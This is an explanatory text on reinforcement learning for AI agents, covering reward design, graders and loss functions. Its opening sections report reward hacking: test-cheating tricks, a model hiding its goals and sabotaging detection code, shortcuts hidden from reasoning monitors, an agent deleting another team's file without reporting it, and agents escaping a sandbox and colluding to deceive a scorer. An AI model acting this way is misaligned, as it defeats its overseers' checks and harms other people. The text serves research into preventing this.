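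### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found that learning to cheat on coding tests can make an agent harmful in ways that go well beyond bad programming. The researchers took a pretrained model and taught it about several ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because an agent could cheat in them. One trick was to end the program with a success code before any tests had run. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

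The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about how to hide them behind a reassuring answer. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. The training had not rewarded any of this other misbehavior. A likely explanation is that the model had learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct from the text it was trained on, so reinforcing the cheating also strengthened the rest.

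Ordinary safety training, based on human preferences about chat responses, helped only where the test resembled a chat. The model then behaved well in conversation and still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is another case of training that covered too few settings. Three remedies worked better:

- The researchers could prevent the cheating in the first place.
- They could make the safety training more varied, so that it included agents' work as well as chat.
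- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting.

The third method, inoculation, reduced the wider misbehavior by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. The instruction apparently led the model to treat cheating as something the user had asked for. Inoculation can also limit the cheating itself when a model learns by imitation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on demonstrations of test hacking, with prompts that requested hacks, and did not learn to hack.

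The study shows that reward hacking can spread in this way, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and picked the vulnerable environments themselves. The result is still a concern for designers who want broad competence, because the same generalization that carries a useful skill into new environments can also carry a bad habit there. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

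### A penalty in the wrong place

An obvious way to discourage cheating is to penalize it. This can look easy because current models often write out their reasoning before they act. A model may state that it is going to skip a step or write code that only passes the test, and a grader could read this and subtract reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

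Before the penalty, a mention of a shortcut was good evidence that the model was taking one. The penalty gave the model two ways to earn more reward, by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training doesn't distinguish between them. The situation resembles the one with the robot's two sensors, which agreed until the environment changed, except that here the training itself broke the agreement. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. (Dragan, as it happens, is also one of the inventors of inverse reward design.)

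### How often agents cheat

The size of the problem now varies enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, including these:

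| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top mean little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, and low rates are evidently possible in these scenarios. We can't tell from the figures which part of a company's training produced them, since a model might cheat less because of better graders, broader safety training, or something else.

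Gray Swan also counts behavior other than deceiving a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That is more like the robot driving over something its designer forgot to penalize than a boat circling for points.

Any such rate also depends on how well the testers detect cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. A model that had learned not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning, as in Google's training run, would presumably be harder to catch.

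A low average doesn't rule out serious incidents either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The designers had written the scorer for agents working alone in a sealed environment, but these agents could communicate with each other and reach much of the internet.

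### Better graders and independent checks

The most direct response is to build better graders. A designer can delete a project's later history, cut off internet access, and have the grader inspect the finished work instead of the agent's description of it. These fixes probably deserve much more money than they get, because a bad grader can waste everything spent on a task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. If a task costs $1,000 to write, doubling that budget to improve the grader raises the total from $3,400 to $4,400, an increase of 29%.

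But each fix addresses a trick that someone has already thought of or observed. It extends the range of situations in which the designer has checked the reward, and a more capable agent may still reach situations outside that range.

Another response is to require several checks to agree. If two graders each miss 5% of cheating attempts and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attempts get past both. But if each also rejects 5% of honest work, the pair rejects almost 10%. A bigger problem is that training doesn't draw cheating attempts at random. Perhaps two or three out of 1,000 possible tricks get past both graders, and those are the ones that earn reward and become more common. The 0.25% figure therefore describes the agent before training and may be badly wrong afterwards. Using two copies of the same language model as graders is even worse, because whatever gets past one will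 probably get past the other.

Checks of different kinds should be harder to fool, for example a test program, a model that reads the code, and a person who looks at a small sample. It also helps to keep at least one check out of the reward and use it only to measure what training has done, so that the agent gets no reward for fooling it. This is a strong argument for Google's policy on written reasoning, because the reasoning can serve as such a check only as long as nobody trains against it. Researchers can still spoil a check indirectly by running many versions of the training and always keeping the one that scores best on it.

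### Testing a reward before training on it

Researchers test agents on levels they kept out of training, and they could test rewards in a similar way. Before training, a designer would run the grader in environments that weren't used to write it, on attempts whose quality people have already judged. These attempts should include good work, lazy work and deliberate cheating, which a capable model can produce if told to get the highest score without doing the task. If any of the cheating outscores honest work, the designer has found a fault before the agent can learn to exploit it. AutoEnv's rule that a weaker model must not consistently earn more than a stronger one is a crude version of this test. It is easy to run, but a flawed reward would pass it if the stronger model were also better at cheating.

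In 2016, OpenAI suggested a more ambitious version, in which an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Since most racing games reward finishing, the agent would infer that CoastRunners does too. OpenAI also warned that if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in all the familiar games, the agent may infer that the penalty is also small in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. Adding environments makes the inferred reward more reliable only if they differ in the ways that will matter later.

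Tests before training can miss flaws in a reward, as the boat race shows. An untrained agent moving at random was very unlikely to discover a well-timed circle through three reappearing targets, and human players had no reason to look for one. The designer would have needed to train an agent for a while and then watch its highest-scoring attempts. It is sensible to do short trial runs like this before a long one, and to look first at the rare successes on tasks that the agent almost always fails.

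A trial run is less informative if the agent is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, meaning that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Such an agent might work honestly throughout a trial because it recognizes that the grader is strict, then cheat when the grader is careless. To detect this, researchers have to vary the grader as well as the task, and include some environments in which cheating looks easy and safe.

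## Loss functions that learn from many environments at once

Even when the reward is right in every environment, an agent can train badly on a mixture of them because the loss function suits only some. The policy loss given earlier multiplies each action's log probability by its advantage, and advantages have the same units as rewards. Suppose one game awards 1 point per target and another awards 1,000. The second game's advantages will be about 1,000 times larger, so it will account for almost all of every update. If the learning rate is low enough to keep training stable in the second game, the agent will learn almost nothing from the first. This problem doesn't arise when training on either game alone, because the designer can adjust the learning rate to suit that game.

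In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out two more sources of imbalance. Games with frequent rewards produce larger returns than games with rare ones, and returns in any game change as the agent gets better at it. Rescaling each game's rewards once, before training, therefore isn't enough.

### Clipping and normalizing

DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This let the researchers use the same learning rate in 49 games, though they trained a separate network on each. But clipping also changes the agent's goal. In games without negative rewards, the agent learns to score as often as possible, even if its total score is lower. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but each earns 1 after clipping, so the agent does better to eat two pellets than one ghost.

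PopArt keeps the original rewards and normalizes what the network learns from them. For each task i, the training program keeps running estimates of the mean return μ_i and its standard deviation σ_i. The part of the network that predicts returns outputs a normalized number n_i, which stands for a return of σ_i n_i + μ_i. The weight on each action in the policy loss becomes

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i$$

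where G is the return after the action. This is the ordinary advantage divided by σ_i, so every game pulls on the policy with roughly similar force.

The estimates of the mean and standard deviation keep changing, which would distort predictions the network has already learned. Suppose the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the network outputs 2, so the predicted return is 10 + 5 × 2 = 20. If the estimates rise to 12 and 8, the same output would give a predicted return of 28. PopArt adjusts the last layer at the same time so that it outputs 1, which keeps the prediction at 20.

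Hessel and colleagues trained one network to play 57 Atari games. The table gives its median score across the games, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player.

| Training method | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The 0.3% score shows that an unadjusted loss can fail almost completely on a mixture. However, the agent was tested on the same games it had trained on, so these scores measure how many games one network can learn, not how well it transfers to new ones. PopArt also needs a task label for each attempt and enough attempts to estimate two statistics per task. These requirements are easy to meet with 57 games but hard to meet when a program keeps writing new environments.

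### Dreamer's fixed settings

Dreamer is a learning method meant to work in a new domain without any adjustment. Hafner and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published it in *Nature* in 2025. The agent learns a world model, then improves its policy on attempts that it imagines inside the model. Several parts of the method deal with scale. One compresses large numbers:

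$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog turns inputs of 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 into 0.69, 6.9 and 13.8. Unlike clipping, it still gives larger outputs for larger inputs, and its inverse, symexp, recovers the original values.

Predicting the average symlog of a return can give the wrong answer when outcomes depend on chance. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the average of the two symlogs is 3.45, which converts back to about 31, although the true average is 500. Dreamer avoids this when it predicts rewards and returns. Its network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values, spaced more widely as they get larger, and the prediction is the average of those values weighted by probability. The loss compares probabilities, so its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the return.

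For the policy loss, Dreamer divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1, according to the settings listed in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024). This brings returns that range over 500 points down to a common scale. The minimum of 1 prevents noise from being magnified into what looks like a strong signal when the agent has barely found any reward and the range is close to zero.

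Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, with one set of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the designer fixes before training). It was the first method to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human demonstrations or a curriculum. The result shows that the training method is general, but each agent is still a specialist because Hafner and colleagues trained a separate one for each task.

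Later work supports the fixed settings but suggests they can be improved. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) applied the method to drones and found that one configuration predicted well in every environment tested. *HarmonyDream* (2023) adjusted the balance between the world model's losses during training and reported much better results than standard Dreamer in Minecraft.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

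GRPO needs no running estimates, because it compares a language model's attempts at the same task with each other. Attempt i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is now the number of attempts in the group. If a designer multiplies all of a task's rewards by 1,000, the advantages don't change. This works even in an environment that the agent meets only once.

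With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of eight attempts with one success has a mean reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. The sum of the absolute advantages roughly measures how strongly the group influences the model's update.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Total pull | Total pull without the division |
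|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 | 1.75 |

With the division, a group with one success gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. The division therefore increases the relative weight of tasks the model rarely solves and, by the same amount, tasks it almost always solves.

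The model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts get the same result. If it solves the task with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that all attempts would get the same result in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more tasks to replace them.

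### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that GRPO's formula biases training and proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer.

One argument for leaving out the division by the standard deviation is that it changes the objective. Without it, training maximizes the average success rate over tasks. With it, and with large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a task's success rate. Raising a task's success rate from 5% to 10% then adds 0.19 to that task's term, while raising another's from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. The designer may want this weighting, but it is a choice about how much each task counts, and it is easy to miss because the division looks like a technical detail. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, adds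 that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable.

A stronger objection applies to environments that involve luck. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that when outcomes are random, dividing by the standard deviation biases the advantages and makes models overconfident. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of rain, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It rains 90% of the time, and the model's forecasts cluster around 90%. A slightly higher forecast raises the reward a little on rainy days and lowers it by nine times as much on dry days. Dry days are nine times rarer, so the two effects cancel and forecasts stay at 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both effects the same size. The more frequent rainy days then outweigh the dry days, and the model learns to forecast more than 90%.

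A simulation by Bay and Yearick of training on 6,000 tasks supports keeping the division. After 150 steps, average success on the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start was 99% with the division and 88% without it. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated task had a single parameter of its own, so practice on one task could not affect another. Part of the difference may come from smaller updates without the division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving it out shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly three for groups of eight, so a fair comparison may need a different learning rate.

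Leaving out the division doesn't remove every bias either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) traces one to the discarded groups. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a success scores 0.99 above its average attempt. But any group of eight that contains a success has a mean of at least 0.125, so the success is credited with at most 0.875. The division rescales this error but doesn't correct it.

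When every reward is 0 or 1, tasks already share a scale, so the division mainly changes their weights. Dividing then makes sense for a designer who cares most about tasks the model rarely solves, provided success doesn't depend much on luck. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight on hard tasks helps with tasks outside the training set.

### Imitation and changed rules

Imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, uses nearly the same loss as reinforcement learning, except that the actions come from demonstrations instead of the model's own attempts, and every advantage is 1. The model becomes more likely to do whatever the demonstrator did.

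Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an 11-billion-parameter model. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, actions used compass directions such as "north" in training, but "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rules each time. Other tests changed the color of the cards or moved the navigation from New York to other cities.

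| What changed in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every test, while imitation reduced it. The most striking drop under imitation was from 80.8% to 1.3%, presumably because the model had learned to answer "north" or "east" regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

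In the card game, the gains under new card values were small and depended on feedback. A checker flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. It also needed some imitation first. Without it, the original model's answers rambled so much that the checker could not grade them, and training failed. After too much imitation, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules.

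Two studies from 2026 show that imitation can transfer much better than this. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions that included long written reasoning. Some scores outside mathematics had fallen after one pass through the data, but after eight passes the model scored 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, up from 44.1% before training, and 55.1% on programming, up from 37.5%. Even training on reasoning from Countdown, an arithmetic game, raised the science score to 53.0%.

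Imitation still needs good demonstrations and a capable model. Training on poor mathematics solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models mostly learned to write longer responses. Ren and colleagues also found that long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, because the models produced justifications for complying as they reasoned, such as that an answer was for educational purposes.

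Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data, because reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts per problem while imitation gets one solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation of one solution per problem did worse. Imitation came close when it used about 39,000 correct attempts, the number reinforcement learning had produced. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match reinforcement learning's total, closed the gap.

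The researchers attribute this to the variety of solution methods in the data. They identified 138 methods in the attempts, most of them rare, and larger datasets included more of the rare ones. Imitation eventually beat reinforcement learning when it used a mixture in which 90% of the attempts came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This is a useful way to pass on what such a model has learned, but it requires training that model first.

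These tests also use questions with a single answer, so they are weaker evidence about agents that act over many steps. For now, the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning seems a sensible default. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which some apparent improvements on that sequence turned out to come from software bugs. After the researchers fixed the bugs, the simple sequence did best.

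### Staying close to the starting model

A model that learns a new task can lose skills it already had, as happened when ALFWorld training lowered success in WebShop. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than models trained by imitation, at equal performance on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can.

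Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities q and p:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when q and p are identical. Suppose a model has to label a picture with any even number, and the first column gives its starting probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, which tends to preserve the proportions between their probabilities. A demonstrator might always answer "8".

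| Answer | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Odd numbers | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the smallest divergence of this kind among all policies that are always right.

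They also ran a similar experiment with a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothes. The more its answers about digits diverged from the starting model's, the more it forgot about clothes. A curve based on divergence (measured in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models.

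Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers wrote demonstrations that kept the divergence as small as possible, a model trained to imitate them forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. When a model learned only from its own successful attempts, with no penalty for failures, it forgot roughly as little as it did under GRPO. Learning from the model's own attempts therefore seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than learning from mistakes.

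Many designers go further and subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The penalty's weight, β, determines how much a change must increase the reward to be worthwhile. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, so their result doesn't depend on it. It is less clear whether the penalty reduces forgetting further, because the training program normally computes it on the task the model is currently learning.

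In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five visual tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and puzzles. The table shows the model's average accuracy across the five tasks, measured first just after it trained on each one and again after it had trained on all five.

| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
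|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation here too, but it still caused a good deal. The penalty helped this model keep its skills, but across three model sizes it consistently slowed learning without reliably improving final accuracy. A penalty computed on puzzles won't detect a change in how a model navigates if its puzzle answers stay almost the same. CPO instead discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and it needs no data from those tasks.

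*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting everywhere. It found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and an often negative one on another, though with only six training runs for each combination of model and dataset.

A designer who still has the old environments can keep them in the training mixture, so that both the reward and the penalty continue to cover them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this in a simplified setting with one old behavior and one new one. If 10% of the demonstrations there show the old behavior, a model trained by imitation ends up giving that behavior 10% probability. In reinforcement learning with a suitable penalty, old examples mainly guard against batches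 that happen to contain none of the old behavior. Forgetting can also happen within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked problems that a model learned to solve and then failed again during one run, and found that replaying successful attempts helped the model keep a wider range of solutions.

### Rewarding an agent for adapting

In an environment with unfamiliar rules, an agent has to find out how things work, not just keep its old skills. The objective can reward this discovery directly. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used such an objective in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), with XLand 2.0, an extension of the world of colored shapes described earlier.

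XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which differ from task to task. Each rule has a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The environment can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine. A wrong combination may destroy an object the agent needs.

In training, an episode consists of between one and six trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory doesn't. Leaving discounting aside, the agent maximizes

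$$\mathbb{E}_{m,k}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_i\right]$$

where m is the task, k is the number of trials and G_i is the return of trial i. What the agent learns in the first trial can therefore earn reward in the later ones.

Suppose a known method earns 0.6 per trial. The agent could instead combine one of two pairs of objects. One pair earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the agent doesn't know which. In a single trial, experimenting earns 0.5 on average, so the known method is better. Over three trials, the known method earns 1.8, while experimenting earns an average of 2.5: 0.5 in the first trial and 1 in each of the others, because either result reveals the right pair. An agent trained only on single trials would have no reason to experiment.

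The network's parameters stay fixed during a test, so learning one task can't overwrite the skills stored in them. The agent adapts only through its memory, which includes its earlier actions and rewards, and it loses what it learned about the task when the episode ends.

The team tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks, and it improved on over 80% of them when given more trials. With a single trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not hurt its single-trial performance.

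The researchers also compared the agent with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials at about the same rate. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores. Only people solved some of the tasks, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in the training tasks. The agent solved others that people did not, and these probably demanded precise control. The comparison covers adaptation after training, which for the agent had lasted 100 billion steps.

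The team then changed one part of the training at a time, using a single run for each version:

| Part changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory | A plain recurrent network adapted poorly. Adding attention, which lets the agent look up specific past moments, recovered most of the loss, and a Transformer did best. |
| Choice of tasks | Filtering out unsuitable tasks worked much better than uniform sampling. Prioritized level replay did better still, especially over many trials. |
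| Number of tasks | A pool of 25 billion gave better results than one of 200 million, most of all for large networks and on the agent's weaker tasks. |
| Starting help | A large network trained from scratch did worse than a small one. It did better once it had first learned to match a small network's choices. |

The length of training episodes mattered too. Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials kept improving for about 13 trials in a test and then stopped. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, kept improving for more than half an hour.

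## Learning the loss function itself from many environments

Researchers wrote every loss described so far by hand, and each includes choices that suit some environments better than others, such as whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A training program can also learn the loss by testing changes to it on many agents and keeping those that raise the agents' returns.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

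Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which uses two networks. The agent, with parameters θ, acts in an environment. A second network, with parameters η, reads the agent's recent experience and produces its loss. In the inner loop, the agent trains on this loss for N updates, moving from its starting parameters θ₀ to θ_N. In the outer loop, the training program adjusts η so that agents trained this way end up with higher returns:

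$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[V_e(\pi_{\theta_N})\right]$$

Here D is a distribution over environments, and V_e is the expected return in environment e of the agent at the end of its training. Since η affects this return only by changing how the agent learns, the outer gradient is a product:

$$\nabla_\eta V_e = \frac{\partial \theta_N}{\partial \eta}\,\frac{\partial V_e}{\partial \theta_N}$$

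The gradient is a product of two factors. The first, ∂θ_N/∂η, is how a small change in the rule would have changed the trained agent, and the second is how that change in the agent would have changed the return. Computing ∂θ_N/∂η requires differentiating through the agent's updates. This takes so much memory that the program differentiates through only a short run of updates at a time, which biases the gradient.

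For a single action, LPG's loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\hat\pi\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(y_\theta(o)\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary policy loss, with the advantage replaced by π̂, a number that the second network outputs. In the second term, y is a list of 30 numbers that the agent outputs alongside its action probabilities, ŷ is the second network's target for them, and α is a weight. Hand-written algorithms usually make the agent predict its return, but nobody specifies what the 30 numbers mean in LPG, so the outer loop learns what the agent should predict.

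The agent needs a prediction like this because the second network reads only 20 steps at a time, and some training episodes last 2,000. If the agent's output at step 20 carries information about later rewards, the second network can credit an action whose reward comes much later. Oh and colleagues found that the learned predictions contained nearly enough information to recover the expected return, and also captured returns at lower discount factors. A version of LPG limited to ordinary return predictions did much worse in the training environments.

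The second network takes as input the rewards, the ends of episodes, the discount factor, the probability of each chosen action and the agent's predictions. It doesn't receive the agent's observations or the names of its actions, so the same rule can train an agent in a game with a different screen and different controls.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments. In ten, an agent collected objects on a grid. In the other five, its first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. They then used LPG to train new agents on Atari games, and these agents outperformed humans in 14 games. But LPG still performed worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, and the researchers had to choose settings such as the learning rate manually for the new games.

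### Losses written as programs

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for loss functions that people can read. Each candidate was a program with at most 20 operations, and the search kept a population of 300. It repeatedly picked 25 programs at random, changed one operation in the best of them, added the result to the population and removed the oldest program. A candidate had to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart (the CartPole task) before the search tried it on anything harder.

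Their starting point in some runs was DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent. A DQN network estimates Q(o, a), the return after taking action a, and minimizes δ², where

$$\delta = Q(o,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(o',a')\big]$$

Q_old is an earlier copy of the network, and o′ is the next observation. When Co-Reyes and colleagues started from random programs and trained on CartPole and a lunar landing game, the search rediscovered exactly this loss. With CartPole alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ. Both searches reached the maximum score in their own training environments, so training on CartPole alone could not have revealed that γ was missing.

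Starting from DQN and using three grid environments, the search found a loss called DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(o,a)$$

DQNReg matched or beat DQN in all the small environments the researchers tested. It also scored higher than published results for DQN and two other algorithms on four Atari games, though four games are a small sample. In Road Runner, it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of the other three algorithms.

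For a fixed target, the loss is lowest when Q is 0.05 below the target, which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate returns. These shortfalls accumulate from step to step, up to 0.05 / (1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.99. A correction of 5 is large in a game worth 1 point but negligible in one worth 100,000. The constant 0.1 therefore suits some reward scales better than others, and Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning it for each environment.

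### Choosing levels for a learning rule

Oh and colleagues had reported that LPG did better on Atari when they trained it on more environments, and that environments with delayed rewards helped especially. But they compared only three training sets, which differed in both the number and kind of environments. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, separated the effects of number and kind by training LPG on different numbers of random grid worlds and testing it on simplified Atari games. Training on more grid worlds helped, but five designed by hand to pose typical learning problems worked better than 64 random ones.

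GROOVE selects levels by regret, but with a different comparison from the one used for agents. On each level, it trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, then scores the level by subtracting the first agent's final return from the A2C agent's. It revisits levels with high scores. A rule trained this way beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one, but was worse than the best hand-written algorithms.

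In grid worlds, Jackson and colleagues could compute regret against the best possible policy exactly, but this surprisingly worked less well than measuring regret against A2C. They suspect that exact regret favors artificially difficult levels, because it ignores how long an agent would need to learn the best policy. A level that no algorithm can learn in the time available is little help in judging which algorithm is better.

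### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, uses the same two loops with full-scale games. Its second network outputs a complete set of target probabilities for the agent's actions, instead of one number for the action taken. If an agent goes left or right with equal probability and the target is 70% left, the loss moves the agent toward 70%. In simplified form,

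$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{u \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat u, u_\theta)$$

where u stands in turn for the action probabilities π and two sets of predictions, y and z. The second network's target for each is û, and D now measures the distance between that target and the agent's output. The predictions y depend on the observation, and z on the observation and a possible action. Neither has a preset meaning. L_aux trains two further outputs whose meaning the designers did fix, including an estimate of the return from each action. In the finished rule, the free predictions often spike before a large reward, and they carry information about how random the agent's future choices will be.

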